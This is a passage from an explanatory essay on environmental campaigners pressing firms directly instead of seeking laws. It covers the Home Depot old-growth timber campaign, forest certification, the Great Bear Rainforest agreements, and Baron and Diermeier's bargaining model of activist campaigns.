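# Private politics versus public regulation in environmental campaigning

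## What private politics is and why environmental campaigners turned to it

Private politics is the attempt by activists to change what a firm does by pressuring it directly, whereas public politics works through legislation, regulators or courts. Environmental groups have long used both, but from the late 1980s many shifted effort from governments to companies. Whether that was wise is still disputed, because campaigners have limited money and volunteers, and a victory over a company may make a law on the same subject more likely or may weaken the demand for it.

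Greenpeace's 2000 campaign against Coca-Cola is a clear example of private politics. Coca-Cola sponsored the Sydney Olympics, and its dispensing machines used hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. David Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, notes that Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress to ban the gases in such machines, which would have been public politics. Greenpeace instead called a boycott and published a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap for people to paste on the machines. Coca-Cola then announced that it would stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

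Baron, an economist at Stanford's business school, introduced the concept in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), two years before he wrote up that case. His theory concerns an activist who wants a firm to change its production methods for the benefit of some group, and who has influence because the public may support the cause. Bastianutti (2011), in *Meeting with David Baron and introducing private politics*, quotes Baron's definitions. He defines politics as people furthering their interests by "imposing their will on others", and calls it private when the parties do not rely on lawmaking or law enforcement, although both may be available to them. Any resolution must therefore come by agreement. The practice is older than the term, since firms and labour unions have a long tradition of bargaining directly, as Balsiger (2014) notes in *Managing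 Protest*.

Several related terms need fixing. A market campaign presses well-known buyers or sellers of a product in order to change how producers make it. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, explain the detour: the public has little hold on a timber company that sells to other businesses, but some of those businesses have brands to protect. The Rainforest Action Network, a US group opposed to logging in old-growth forests, therefore pressed the grocery chain Trader Joe's, which eventually agreed to stop buying paper products from the timber company Weyerhaeuser. (Its campaign against the retailer Home Depot is better known.)

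Self-regulation is restraint that a firm or industry adopts without a legal duty. When campaigners attacked large banks over the projects they financed, the banks wrote the Equator Principles, guidelines on environmental and social risk. Balsiger observes that the banks took up some of the campaigners' demands but limited the guidelines to project finance and left out the accountability mechanisms the campaigners had asked for.

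Private governance is a wider term for rules that non-state bodies write and enforce. Vandenbergh (2013), in *Private Environmental Governance*, also includes monitoring and settling disputes. He notes that corporations report that their customers' contracts constrain their use of toxic chemicals more than the federal toxics statute does. Certification is one instrument of private governance. An auditor confirms that a producer meets a published standard, and the product usually carries a label to show this. In 1990 the Rainforest Alliance, a New York group, certified the plantations of Java's state forestry corporation as "well-managed". Synnott (2005), in *Some notes on the early years of FSC*, calls this the first third-party certification of forest management and says the decision later led to some grief.

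### The target of a campaign and its aim

These definitions classify campaigns by how they seek change rather than by what they seek, so a protest against a company may still demand a law. In May 2001 Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the student group People & Planet launched a boycott of Exxon Mobil's filling stations because the company refused to address global warming. The columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Baron quotes, described how such a boycott should work: consumers press the filling stations, the stations press the oil companies, and the companies press governments to change public policy.

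Activists can also use public politics to put pressure on a company. Baron and Diermeier list "regulatory risk" among the ways of harming a company: activists draw politicians to an issue, and the uncertainty makes it more expensive for the company to raise capital. Lobbying can therefore succeed without a vote if the company gives way first. A group may also keep its aim but change its target, as the Sierra Club did in 2002. After the US Senate declined to raise fuel-economy standards for cars, the club's director, Carl Pope, announced that "we're going now to the customers".

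Governments sometimes join private campaigns themselves. During the 1995 boycott of Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in deep water, Germany's economics minister announced that his ministry would take part. He was using the state's buying power, and no law changed. Knowing whom campaigners targeted is therefore not enough to tell whether private pressure or public regulation worked. Legislators may have responded to a boycott that barely reduced sales, and companies may have changed their practices because of a bill that never passed.

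### Why groups that had won statutes turned to companies

Baron describes four stages in this turn in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016). The environmental movement began by building awareness, after Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring*. Activists then concentrated on government and helped bring about the wave of social regulation of the 1970s. When that wave began to fade, many of them targeted firms directly. Some firms would have taken too many resources to target or had little to fear from a campaign, so activists learned to reach them through their suppliers and distributors. This exposed many more companies to pressure, and in the last stage more of them regulated themselves to avoid becoming targets, some in partnership with the groups that had been attacking them.

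Baron's account is a one-page preface to an economic model, and it needs checking against what happened. The evidence supports his claim that American lawmaking slowed. In *An Introduction to Private Environmental Governance*, Vandenbergh, Light and Salzman count roughly two dozen major environmental statutes that Congress adopted from 1970 to 1990. According to Vandenbergh, it adopted none from 1991 to 2012. Hostility to the environment in Congress does not fully explain the change, because attempts to cut back existing laws failed too. General public support for environmental protection stayed strong, and Vandenbergh suggests that people kept expressing the same preferences in markets. Michael Brune, who directed the Rainforest Action Network, gave Baron much the same reason: "We felt we could create more democracy in the marketplace than in the government."

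The deadlock in Washington that set in after 1990 can help to explain why private politics spread and lasted in the United States, but it cannot explain campaigns that began earlier. Friends of the Earth in Britain published its first *Good Wood Guide* in 1987, three years before Congress passed the last of its big environmental statutes. The guide sorted hundreds of timber dealers and retailers by their part in destroying rainforest, and put Harrods and the hardware chain B&Q in the worst class. Several conservation groups were already promoting boycotts of tropical timber.

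Geography explains more of them. The forests were in Malaysia, Indonesia or Bolivia, where British and American statutes did not apply and governments often did not enforce their own laws. In 1988 the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), a body of timber-producing and timber-consuming countries, commissioned a survey of its tropical members. Synnott, a forester who wrote one of its chapters and later became the first director of the Forest Stewardship Council, reports that it found about 200,000 hectares of tropical moist forest under management for sustained timber production in all the countries examined, an amount the survey called negligible. He also recalls a meeting in La Paz with a senior Bolivian official about the difficulty of enforcing forest rules. A woman interrupted to ask for permits to export alligator skins, despite a hunting ban. The official told her it was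 impossible, then changed this to "difficult" and arranged to see her the next day.

But the shops that sold the timber were in London and New York. Campaigners on labour conditions were in a similar position. Clothing brands such as Nike had their goods made in subcontractors' factories, and these campaigners also targeted the brands.

An importing country could still act at its own border, as Austria tried to do in 1992. Its parliament required a label on all imported tropical timber to show that it came from sustainable sources, and raised the tariff on such timber by 70 per cent. Indonesia and Malaysia protested under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that then governed world trade. Within a year Austria had cancelled the increase and made the labels voluntary. Bartley (2004), in *Certified Globalization*, sees this as part of a general pattern in which free-trade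 advocates classed environmental and labour standards as trade barriers, governments then looked unable to enforce them, and some campaigners turned to private rules instead.

### The forest convention that failed at Rio

A treaty was still possible. At their Houston summit in July 1990, the leaders of the large industrial democracies called for a convention on forests by 1992, but the idea met hostility in the South, as India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention* describes. Malaysia, with India's support, opposed it from the first preparatory meeting for the Earth Summit, the United Nations conference held in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. They argued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Earth Summit's Forest Treaty Is Pruned Back* (1992), that countries which had logged much of their own forest were in no position to dictate to others. The United States wanted stronger language,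 but it had weakened its bargaining position by having just fended off targets in the climate treaty and refused to sign the one on biological diversity.

The delegates settled for a statement of principles whose title begins "Non-legally binding". In the summit's action plan, they agreed only to "consider the need for and the feasibility of" international arrangements on forests. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 1992* (1992) noted that this wording was convenient for everyone. Malaysia and its allies could report at home that they had resisted committing to negotiate a binding treaty, while the industrialised countries could report a small step towards one.

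Drawing on interviews and documents of the period, Davenport (2005) argues in *An Alternative Explanation for the Failure of the UNCED Forest Negotiations* that the United States, the first state to propose the treaty, stood to gain too little at home to justify the cost of winning over the opponents. Most other accounts blame the failure on sovereignty. Humphreys (1994) records that tropical forest countries had tried to trade some conservation for money and technology, which fits Davenport's explanation better than it fits an objection purely on principle. If Davenport is right, a forest treaty was possible in 1992, but the United States was unwilling to pay for the opponents' agreement. The turn to firms then looks less like a necessity and more like a response to how much governments were willing to spend.

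Governments sidestepped the treaty proposal again when the United Nations reviewed progress in 1997. By then, the United States and most environmental organisations opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Main Issue at Environment Summit* (1997).

### The two councils

Plans to certify timber predate the Rio summit, although the Forest Stewardship Council's *Our History* describes the organisation as the work of people who came together after Rio had failed. In 1989 the British government brought to the ITTO a proposal, drafted with Friends of the Earth, to study the labelling of timber from well-managed forests. Malaysia strongly opposed it, Indonesia and Cameroon backed Malaysia, and the British removed every mention of labels and certification from the stated objectives. Synnott says that those who wanted certification then decided they would have to do it themselves. They had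 a tentative name by April 1991 and an interim board by March 1992, three months before the summit. They gained stronger backing after Rio. Bartley writes that the conservation group WWF and others made certification a core project mainly after the treaty failed.

Campaigners turned to certification partly because they were dissatisfied with earlier tactics. The *Good Wood Guide* had given its seal of approval to many companies merely because they sold no tropical timber, and Friends of the Earth dropped the seal in 1990. WWF thought a general boycott was indiscriminate and gave nobody a reason to manage forests better. Synnott believes that everyone at the 1991 meeting saw certification as an alternative to bans and boycotts, though he concedes that the minutes do not mention this. Other campaigners were scornful of certification, including Rettet den Regenwald, a Hamburg group that warned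 in 1993 that the scheme could give the timber industry a "green veneer".

Environmental groups, timber traders and social organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) at an assembly in Toronto in October 1993. The FSC sets standards for forest management and accredits the auditors who certify forests against them. Its members vote in blocs of fixed weight, which at first gave economic interests 25 per cent of the vote and social and environmental interests 75 per cent. Much of the FSC's early money came from the budget for Austria's abandoned timber law.

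In 1997, WWF and Unilever, then a leading seafood processor, created the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) to certify fisheries. According to MSC (2018), Unilever wanted secure fish stocks after the collapse of Canada's Grand Banks cod. The MSC became independent of both founders in 1999. It has no voting members because consultants who had watched the FSC's quarrelsome first general assembly advised against them.

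### Three answers

People who have studied or lived through this history disagree about which route campaigners should prefer. Some favor pressing firms, because a company with a brand to protect can act while legislatures are deadlocked, and its purchasing rules can cover forests and factories that domestic laws do not. Others favor seeking law, because some firms have too little to fear from any campaign and because, as Bartley warns, governments may otherwise only supplement private rules. Still others favor doing both, because firms concede more readily under the threat of law, and a firm that has conceded has a reason to want its competitors bound as well.

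## The campaigns against sellers of old-growth timber

Home Depot, the American chain of home-improvement stores, owned no logging operations, but in the late 1990s it became the main target of the campaign to save old-growth forests (forests never logged commercially). It sold cedar from British Columbia, mahogany from the Amazon and lauan, a trade name for rainforest hardwoods from Indonesia and Malaysia used in doors and plywood. In August 1999, after two years of protests, the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered areas. Its main competitors soon made similar promises, and in 2000 logging companies in British Columbia agreed to a truce with environmentalists.

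### Two earlier promises

The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) first pressed Home Depot in 1991, over lauan plywood. According to Rainforest Relief, a New York group that later joined the campaign, Home Depot's vice-president for environmental affairs pushed the company towards certified wood and tested an interior door with a different facing, but he left around 1994 and the company let the work lapse. RAN's 1998 campaign article *Fueling the chain saws* quotes a public commitment from 1992, in which the company said it had "begun a de facto phaseout" of products whose wood it could not show to be sustainable.

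In February 1997 the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) launched a boycott of old-growth redwood with a full-page newspaper advertisement and letters to 7,000 lumber dealers, architects and contractors, according to BuildingGreen's *Old-Growth Redwood Boycott* (1997). In May Home Depot announced that it had stopped buying the wood. RAN was pleased at first, telling members in *The Home Depot Decides Not to Sell Old-Growth Redwood* that the chain would now take only second- and third-growth lumber from its supplier.

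By the autumn campaigners were accusing the company of breaking its word, but accounts differ on what it had promised. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of campaign histories, describes the 1997 promise as covering all old-growth wood, whereas RAN's notice mentions only redwood. Sprawl-Busters records a complaint from October 1997 that Home Depot had given up redwood but still sold similar woods from British Columbia and the tropics. Those sales would not breach a promise limited to redwood, though they are hard to reconcile with the 1992 statement. *Home Depot's Old Promises/Old Growth* (Norman, 1999) quotes a Californian timber dealer as saying that old-growth redwood was still on the racks, which would breach even a promise limited to redwood.

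### Why the campaigners chose Home Depot

Soon afterwards, RAN's old-growth organiser explained the choice to target retailers in *Felling the Lumbering Giants* (Krill, 2001). Krill writes that forest groups had usually fought particular timber sales or logging companies, and that their victories had often just moved the logging elsewhere. Cedar from British Columbia became the leading substitute for redwood when RAN campaigned for California's Headwaters Forest, a large stand of old redwoods. When RAN campaigned for Clayoquot Sound in British Columbia, the logging company MacMillan Bloedel agreed to spare the sound and log further north instead, in what campaigners call the Great Bear Rainforest. Wood from the Great Bear and the Amazon ended up in the same stores, so a campaign against the stores could cover both forests, and a retailer could not satisfy it by switching from one to the other.

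Home Depot was the biggest of these stores. Krill puts its share of the American lumber market at 10 per cent. Other accounts, including Herrera's in *RAN30*, put its share of the world's lumber market at close to 10 per cent, which is doubtful. The company says it sells less than 1 per cent of all the wood cut worldwide, though that total includes firewood and pulp.

It had also advertised its concern for the environment, so campaigners could cite its own statements against it. The company was growing fast. RAN noted that the company had over 700 stores and expected to have more than 1,300 by the end of 2001, so it would need local approval for hundreds of new sites.

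Campaigners had a precedent in Britain. According to RAN, B&Q and two of its competitors had cancelled contracts with suppliers of old-growth products, though the *Good Wood Guide* had once put B&Q in its worst class. Greenpeace (2010), in a statement first issued in response to the 1999 pledge, said that B&Q had nearly cleared such products from its shelves. Both groups were using B&Q's example to shame an American company and had no reason to look hard for exceptions, so their praise is weak evidence of what B&Q sold.

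### Protests, planning fights and a shareholder vote

Groups in 30 states demonstrated against Home Depot in October 1997. On 14 October 1998, a coalition led by RAN began a larger national campaign with protests at 75 of the chain's 713 stores. The coalition included Greenpeace, Earth First!, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). Protesters chained themselves to shelves and led customers on "dead rainforest tours" of the aisles. E Magazine's *Making Change, One Share at a Time* recounts that they also took over store intercoms to announce a special on old-growth timber in aisle 23. Krill counts more than 600 demonstrations and more than 250,000 letters, calls, faxes and signatures.

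Campaigners also used local planning to put pressure on Home Depot. American Lands Alliance's *Home Depot announces commitment to stop selling old-growth wood* reports that the groups fought the company's expansion at city council meetings. Krill lists refusals of zoning permits among the pressures on the company, and E Magazine reports that the protests slowed the opening of new stores. None of the three sources gives the number of stores affected or the cost of the delays. These fights combined private and public politics, because a council uses state power when it refuses a permit.

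In May 1999, Home Depot's shareholders voted on a resolution asking the company to phase out old-growth wood. Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, and the As You Sow Foundation had filed the resolution, and they wrote to about 4,000 shareholders and telephoned 150 institutions. At the meeting, security guards shoved RAN's Michael Brune away from the microphone and kept out a delegation from the Nuxalk, an indigenous people of the Great Bear region. Two days later the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Home Depot Meeting Bars Indian". The resolution won 11.8 per cent of the votes. (The Global Nonviolent Action Database reports a nine-to-one vote in favour of ending the sales, which seems to reverse the result.) But at the same meeting the chief executive, Arthur Blank, named old-growth wood as one of his three priorities.

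Brune called the resolution "the final straw". Krill gives some credit to an activist in a bear costume who attached himself to the rafters of a Toronto store. The head of Home Depot Canada told RAN that she had ignored the protests until "you guys put that monkey in my store". Blank denied that he was responding to "any extreme group". None of the campaigners reports a fall in sales, so if the pressure worked, it probably worked through embarrassment, delay and fear of what customers might do later.

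### What the pledge said and who followed

On 26 August 1999 Blank announced that Home Depot would stop selling wood products from "environmentally sensitive areas". By the end of 2002 it would eliminate wood from "endangered areas", including "certain lauan, redwood and cedar products", and it would give preference to certified wood.

The pledge set a firm deadline but did not define which wood had to be gone by then. Campaigners had asked for an end to old-growth wood, while the pledge covered wood from "endangered areas". A buyer can at least try to trace a forest's history to establish whether it is old growth, but needs a list or map to tell whether an area is endangered, and Blank named none. The word "certain" left the company free to decide which lauan it would drop, and the "preference" for certified wood set no quantity. American Lands Alliance noticed that Home Depot preferred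 to say "endangered areas", but treated the term as equivalent to "old growth" when it announced the victory.

There was also very little certified wood available. Norman put it at 1 per cent of lumber sold worldwide. Two years later, a WWF ecologist said in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling* that Home Depot could exhaust the global supply "in about a day".

Lowe's, the second-largest chain, wrote to RAN within two months to promise a stronger and faster policy, before anyone organised a demonstration against it. The policy it published in August 2000 was more specific than Blank's pledge. BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies* reported that the company had promised to identify ancient forests and stop buying from them, and had named the FSC as its preferred certifier. By early 2001 six more of the ten largest home-improvement chains had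 made commitments. Two of the largest house builders, Centex and Kaufman & Broad, gave in a week before a planned day of protest. Krill estimated that these companies together accounted for over 20 per cent of wood sales in the United States.

The campaign against one retailer led other chains to make promises too, but these promises left the same terms undefined. Two of the chains, Wickes Lumber and Lanoga, were soon claiming that the Great Bear Rainforest was not endangered.

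### What Home Depot bought afterwards

Home Depot appears to have missed its deadline, at least as the campaigners understood it. Around 2002 Rainforest Relief still found lauan doors, western red cedar shingles and tool handles of ramin, another rainforest hardwood, in the company's stores. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, more than 70 per cent of Home Depot's products were free of old-growth wood by 2003, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share in 1999.

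Trillium Asset Management, which met the company's managers every year, was more favourable. Its paper *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy*, written for the fifth anniversary, says that Home Depot could now trace the origin and species of all its wood, down to the handles of brooms and hammers. It had cut its purchases from Indonesia by more than 85 per cent. It also had working definitions, under which it refused 40 suspect tree species unless the supplier had a legal export permit, and uncertified wood from the ten forest regions that WWF considered most vulnerable. The company was not solely to blame for the remaining vagueness, because environmental groups had themselves struggled for years to agree on a map of endangered forests.

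Eighteen years later, Home Depot's *Wood Purchasing Policy* (2022) did not include these lists. It repeated the promise to eliminate wood from "endangered regions" and added only that uncertified wood from the Amazon, the Congo Basin, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands was unacceptable. NRDC's *Home Depot*, published the same year, calls the phrase "as meaningless as it is longstanding". It points out that the company said on its own website that there was "limited scientific consensus" on which regions were endangered.

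In its 2022 policy, the company also acknowledges that carrying out the pledge required "minor changes" to its supply chain, and that the proportions it bought from each country stayed about the same from 1999 to 2020. But it reports moving more than 90 per cent of its cedar purchases to second- and third-growth forests in the United States, and more than 80 per cent of the lauan in its doors to "more sustainable sources". The country proportions could stay about the same despite the large cut in Indonesia because the tropical countries that campaigners worried about supplied so little of the company's wood (Indonesia's share was 0.39 per cent in 2022). These percentages are the company's own, and the policy gives no volume of old-growth wood for any year, so an outsider cannot calculate how much less of it the company sold.

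Home Depot investors returned to the subject in May 2022, when nearly two-thirds of the votes supported a resolution asking for a report on deforestation and damage to primary forests, according to NRDC's *Home Depot Investors Call for Major Forest Policy Renovation*. The board had opposed the resolution, while Lowe's had agreed to an identical request without a vote.

Home Depot responded in January 2024 by replacing "endangered regions" in its purchasing policy with a list of places. Wood from the Amazon, the Congo Basin, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands must still carry FSC certification. By the end of fiscal year 2026, the departments that buy most of the company's wood must ensure that any wood from ten more regions, including Borneo and the Brazilian Cerrado, comes from plantations or is certified under any recognised scheme. An auditor could check compliance with these rules,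 which was impossible with the 1999 pledge.

However, none of the listed regions is in North America, which supplies about 80 per cent of the company's wood. NRDC's *On Forests, Home Depot Fails to Meet the Moment* calls this "a North America-sized hole" and criticizes the policy for ignoring the clear-cutting of old forests that later grow back. The accompanying supplier survey, in Home Depot's *Sustainable Forestry Report* (2024), found that 61.6 per cent of the company's wood had some kind of certification. Only 4.2 per cent reached customers as FSC-certified, 25 years after the company first promised to prefer such wood.

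### What changed in the forests

The best measurement of the campaigns' effect on forests comes from Chile, where timber companies were clearing natural forest to plant pine and eucalyptus. After the group ForestEthics advertised against Chilean timber in American newspapers, Home Depot helped bring environmental groups together with the two largest forestry companies, CMPC and Arauco. In 2003 the companies agreed not to clear natural forest on their land. Chile's parliament did not pass its native forest law until 2007, after 15 years of debate.

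Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, compared changes in clearing on properties covered by this agreement with changes on similar properties outside any scheme. The agreement reduced the share of natural forest converted to plantation each year by about 0.5 percentage points, give or take 0.3. Before 2001, the average property in their sample had been converting 2.35 per cent a year. They found no sign that clearing had moved to neighbouring properties. The reduction looks modest given that the companies had promised to stop altogether, but the study's second period began in 2001 and so includes some clearing from before the promise. The agreement and two certification schemes together saved about 3,800 hectares, while owners in the sample converted 124,000 hectares between 1986 and 2011.

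There is no comparable estimate for Indonesia. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2001 that deforestation there had almost doubled in a decade, and other buyers could take the wood Home Depot refused. Its reporter also visited Inhutani I, a state logging company that was seeking FSC certification because Home Depot's threat had made it fear losing customers. Illegal loggers had invaded its forest and were felling the trees it had promised to spare. The company could not stop them, and local officials did nothing.

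### The Great Bear Rainforest

In British Columbia, campaigners could press the logging companies and the provincial government at the same time. The Great Bear Rainforest covers 6.4 million hectares of the province's north and central coast, an area the size of Ireland, and is home to 26 First Nations (indigenous peoples with their own governments). In 1998 RAN listed two of Home Depot's suppliers, International Forest Products and Western Forest Products, among the greatest threats to the forest. RAN said that companies had already logged all but 68 of British Columbia's 353 pristine watersheds. First Nations also objected because companies were logging territories to which they often had no legal title. According to Mongabay (2016), First Nations and environmentalists fought the industry and the provincial government until 2000, when all sides called a ceasefire and commissioned an independent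 scientific analysis of the forest.

The truce came within about a year of Home Depot's pledge. Krill reports that some of the largest logging companies agreed with RAN and the Sierra Club to suspend logging in the areas that mattered most for conservation, and Trillium credits pressure from Home Depot and other buyers. The *Vancouver Sun*, quoted in Steins's *The New Environmentalism* (2004), wrote that Blank's statement had done more to change the province's logging than "10 years of environmental wars and decades of government regulations". The timing suggests that the statement had some influence, but the comparison is unfair to the blockades and other protests, because without them Home Depot would have had no reason to make a statement about British Columbia's cedar.

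At first, the talks that followed were mainly between companies and environmental groups, who argued over ecosystem-based management, which limits logging to what the forest and its communities can sustain. Curran (2017), in the *McGill Law Journal*, says that First Nations and the province then negotiated with each other as governments. In 2006 all the parties announced the Great Bear Rainforest Agreements. Turning them into binding rules took another ten years, with interim land-use orders in 2009 and a final order and the Great Bear Rainforest (Forest Management) Act in 2016.

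The 2016 settlement put 85 per cent of the forest, or 3.1 million hectares, off limits to industrial logging, according to Common Dreams' *Final Agreement Will Permanently Safeguard 85 Percent of Great Bear Rainforest* (2016). Two decades earlier, less than 10 per cent was protected, according to the National Observer (2016). Companies may log the other 550,000 hectares under stricter rules. They may cut 2.5 million cubic metres a year for ten years, according to Macklin's *B.C. introduces the Great Bear Rainforest Act* (2016).

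The campaign saved less than these areas suggest, because forests differ in value. A study of the central coast found that for decades loggers had taken the most valuable stands first, and its co-author Ken Lertzman told the National Observer (2022) that "we have really depleted these high-value elements of the landscape". Curran describes a further target of returning 70 per cent of the rainforest to old growth, which can be met only if logged stands have time to age.

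Pressure from customers best explains why the companies began to negotiate in 2000, but it explains much less about the final terms. Retailers could not settle who had authority over the land by refusing to buy cedar, and First Nations won concessions that no American boycott had demanded. Marilyn Slett, president of the alliance Coastal First Nations, told Coast Mountain News that the Act gave them more access to forestry and ownership of more carbon credits. Coastal First Nations' *Great Bear Rainforest Agreement* says that the settlement returned decision-making power to them.

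The province had opposed the campaigners in the 1990s and joined the settlement late, but only the province could bind every company on the coast, including those with no well-known customers to lose. Companies that had already accepted limits had reason to welcome this. In the Government of British Columbia (2016) announcement, the chief forester of Interfor (formerly International Forest Products) said the Act gave the industry "certainty" about where and under what rules it could operate. The market campaign, the land claims and the planning all took place on the same coast in the same years, so it is impossible to say whether the province would have legislated without the boycott.

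## The case for putting pressure on firms

British Columbia's government opposed the campaigners through the 1990s, but the logging companies began to negotiate, largely because distant customers were threatening to buy elsewhere. People who favour putting pressure on firms think this can happen often enough to base a strategy on. A few large buyers purchase from many producers and can set terms in countries whose laws campaigners cannot change. Their managers can also decide faster than a legislature.

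Baron and Diermeier quote two campaigners who had tried both routes. Michael Brune of RAN said that companies "were more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were". Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, complained that lobbying government "takes forever and can easily be counter-lobbied by corporations".

### Private action while legislatures are blocked

Michael Vandenbergh, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Jonathan Gilligan, an environmental scientist there, have developed this argument most fully for climate change. In *Beyond Gridlock* (2015), they accept that a government price on carbon would be the best policy and call private action "second-best". But they think scholars give too little attention to what they call policy plasticity, meaning how far any organisation can put a policy into effect. They thought a national and international carbon price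 unlikely within ten years. They also cite an estimate from the US Council of Economic Advisers that each decade of delay raises the cost of cutting emissions by about 40 per cent. A weaker measure that starts now may therefore be worth more than a stronger one that starts much later.

They also estimated that, even with the policies governments were likely to adopt, the world would emit an average of about 4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide a year between 2016 and 2025 than a path to 2°C of warming allowed. By their estimate, private initiatives could cut about 1 billion tonnes of that a year and so help to "buy a decade". Half of this cut would come from households, through measures such as better information about energy use. Only the other half, an eighth of the gap, would come from companies, and some of them would save fuel for their own benefit without any campaign. The estimate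 is a projection of what private action could do, and *Going Private* (2018), a Berkeley law professor's assessment of their later book *Beyond Politics*, likewise credits them with a strong case for its "potential".

Their evidence on supply chains is more directly relevant to campaigns. Suppliers account for roughly three-quarters of the emissions associated with goods in the United States, and Walmart alone had 10,000 suppliers in China. In 2010 Walmart promised, with the Environmental Defense Fund, to cut 20 million tonnes of emissions from its supply chain. *Beyond Politics Webinar at the Environmental Law Institute*, a page on Gilligan's website, reports that Walmart exceeded that target. A contract between two companies also raises fewer objections about sovereignty than demands between governments, such as those Malaysia had resisted at Rio. Vandenbergh and Gilligan add that a Chinese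 supplier whose customers want lower emissions has a reason to lobby its own government for cleaner electricity.

Pressure on Western firms has limited reach across borders. In 2007 exports to the United States and Europe accounted for about a quarter of China's emissions, and that share was expected to shrink as Chinese consumers bought more. Western buyers had no contracts through which to influence most of the rest.

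The premise that government is blocked has, if anything, become stronger in the United States. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Gaskin (2026), in *The EPA's Retreat on Emissions Threatens to Make ESG Reporting More Complicated*, describes that finding as the foundation for virtually all federal climate regulation. As the rollback began, Thorpe, Vandenbergh and Tzankova (2025) argued in *Companies will still face pressure to manage for climate change* that customers, investors, employees and lenders would keep pressing companies. They wrote that companies, in responding to their own risks, "help buy time" until the political system acts.

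Private campaigns are not always quick, though. RAN allows three to five years for each campaign, at a yearly cost of $1 million, and it spent eight years campaigning against two Mitsubishi companies over rainforest timber. It is fair to compare this with a legislature, which may take fifteen years to act, as Chile's did over its native forests, or may never act.

Vandenbergh and Gilligan concede that private action would not be worthwhile if it made a carbon price less likely. They consider the risk low because Congress had failed to pass even bipartisan energy efficiency bills, so there was little legislation for private action to displace. Their reasoning would no longer hold if Congress became able to pass such legislation.

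### Authority that comes from buyers

A company can drop a promise when the protesters go home. Benjamin Cashore, a political scientist who studies forestry, has asked how private rules could bind firms more durably. His *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) called such arrangements "non-state market-driven" governance, with forest certification as the most advanced case. *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell 2009) summarises the theory. The state does not use its authority to require compliance, and producers and buyers along the supply chain weigh the costs and benefits of joining. The rules address social or environmental problems, and a standing procedure lets the interested parties revise them. Someone must also verify that members comply, which separates certification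 from a company's own code of conduct.

Campaigns matter most at the start. The first firms to join are those that activists have shamed or boycotted, along with those that already meet most of the standard. The scheme then has to attract firms that are under less pressure and would have to change more, and these tend to stay out unless it relaxes its rules. If it refuses, industry may set up a rival label with easier terms. Only if the scheme survives this stage do companies and campaigners come to treat it as the proper place to settle their disputes, which Cashore calls political legitimacy. (Whether it would deserve that standing is a separate question.)

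In *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets*, Cashore (2015) reports that leading forest companies in British Columbia withdrew their support for the Forest Stewardship Council when its standards became much tougher than the province's already strict rules. Cashore advises giving firms that already face strict regulation quick and easy approval, because the real improvement comes from the laggards who join later. Campaigners who want the highest possible standard from every member will find this advice hard to accept.

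### The model of a campaign

Cashore's theory starts with firms that have already felt pressure, while Baron and Diermeier model the pressure itself. In their model, an activist group chooses a company and makes a demand, with a reward if the company agrees and a harm if it refuses. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a credible promise to leave the company alone. The harm might be a boycott, demonstrations, criticism of named executives or trouble recruiting students.

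If π stands for the company's profit, x₀ for its current practices and x for the practices demanded, the company gives in when

π(x) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

where r is the value of the reward and h the cost of the harm. In other words, it agrees when compliance costs no more than the reward and the avoided harm together.

Suppose a retailer would have to spend 10 million to stop selling a certain timber, and would have a 40 per cent chance of losing 30 million in business if it refused. Its expected loss from refusing is 12 million, so it gives in even without a reward. A timber trader with no public brand faces the same 10 million cost but could lose only 1 million in business, so it would refuse even if that loss were certain. The retailer, unlike the trader, is brand-sensitive, meaning that it would lose customers, staff or investors if its reputation suffered.

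The retailer would also have agreed to a harder demand. Activists who knew its position could have asked for changes costing up to 12 million, or up to 18 million if the chance of losing the business rose to 60 per cent. They could have got changes costing at most 1 million from the trader.

In practice activists do not know whether a company will bargain at all. Baron and Diermeier therefore suppose that it is responsive with probability p and otherwise refuses on principle. The activists must pay to inflict harm only if the company refuses, so a large threat is cheap to make against a company that will probably give in. In the simplest version of the model, the best threat is

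h = pγ / 2ηβ(1 − p)

where γ is the value activists place on each unit of improvement, η is what that unit costs the company, and β measures how expensive the company is to harm. With γ set at 2 and the other costs at 1, the results (in invented millions) are:

| Chance that the company is responsive | Threatened harm | Reward | Cost of the demand to the company | Voluntary change that would forestall the campaign |
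| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 10 | 4.5 |

The demand is five times as large in the last row as in the first, although the company's practices are the same in both. If harming the company cost twice as much, the threat in each row would halve and the demand would shrink with it.

The last column shows why a company might change before anyone protests. Activists give up the chance of a larger win for a smaller one without the expense or risk of a campaign, so the company can settle for less than half of what a campaign would demand. But if the activists might still campaign after winning the concession, the company does better to wait. Even a group that keeps its word cannot stop other groups from campaigning.

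### Which companies activists choose

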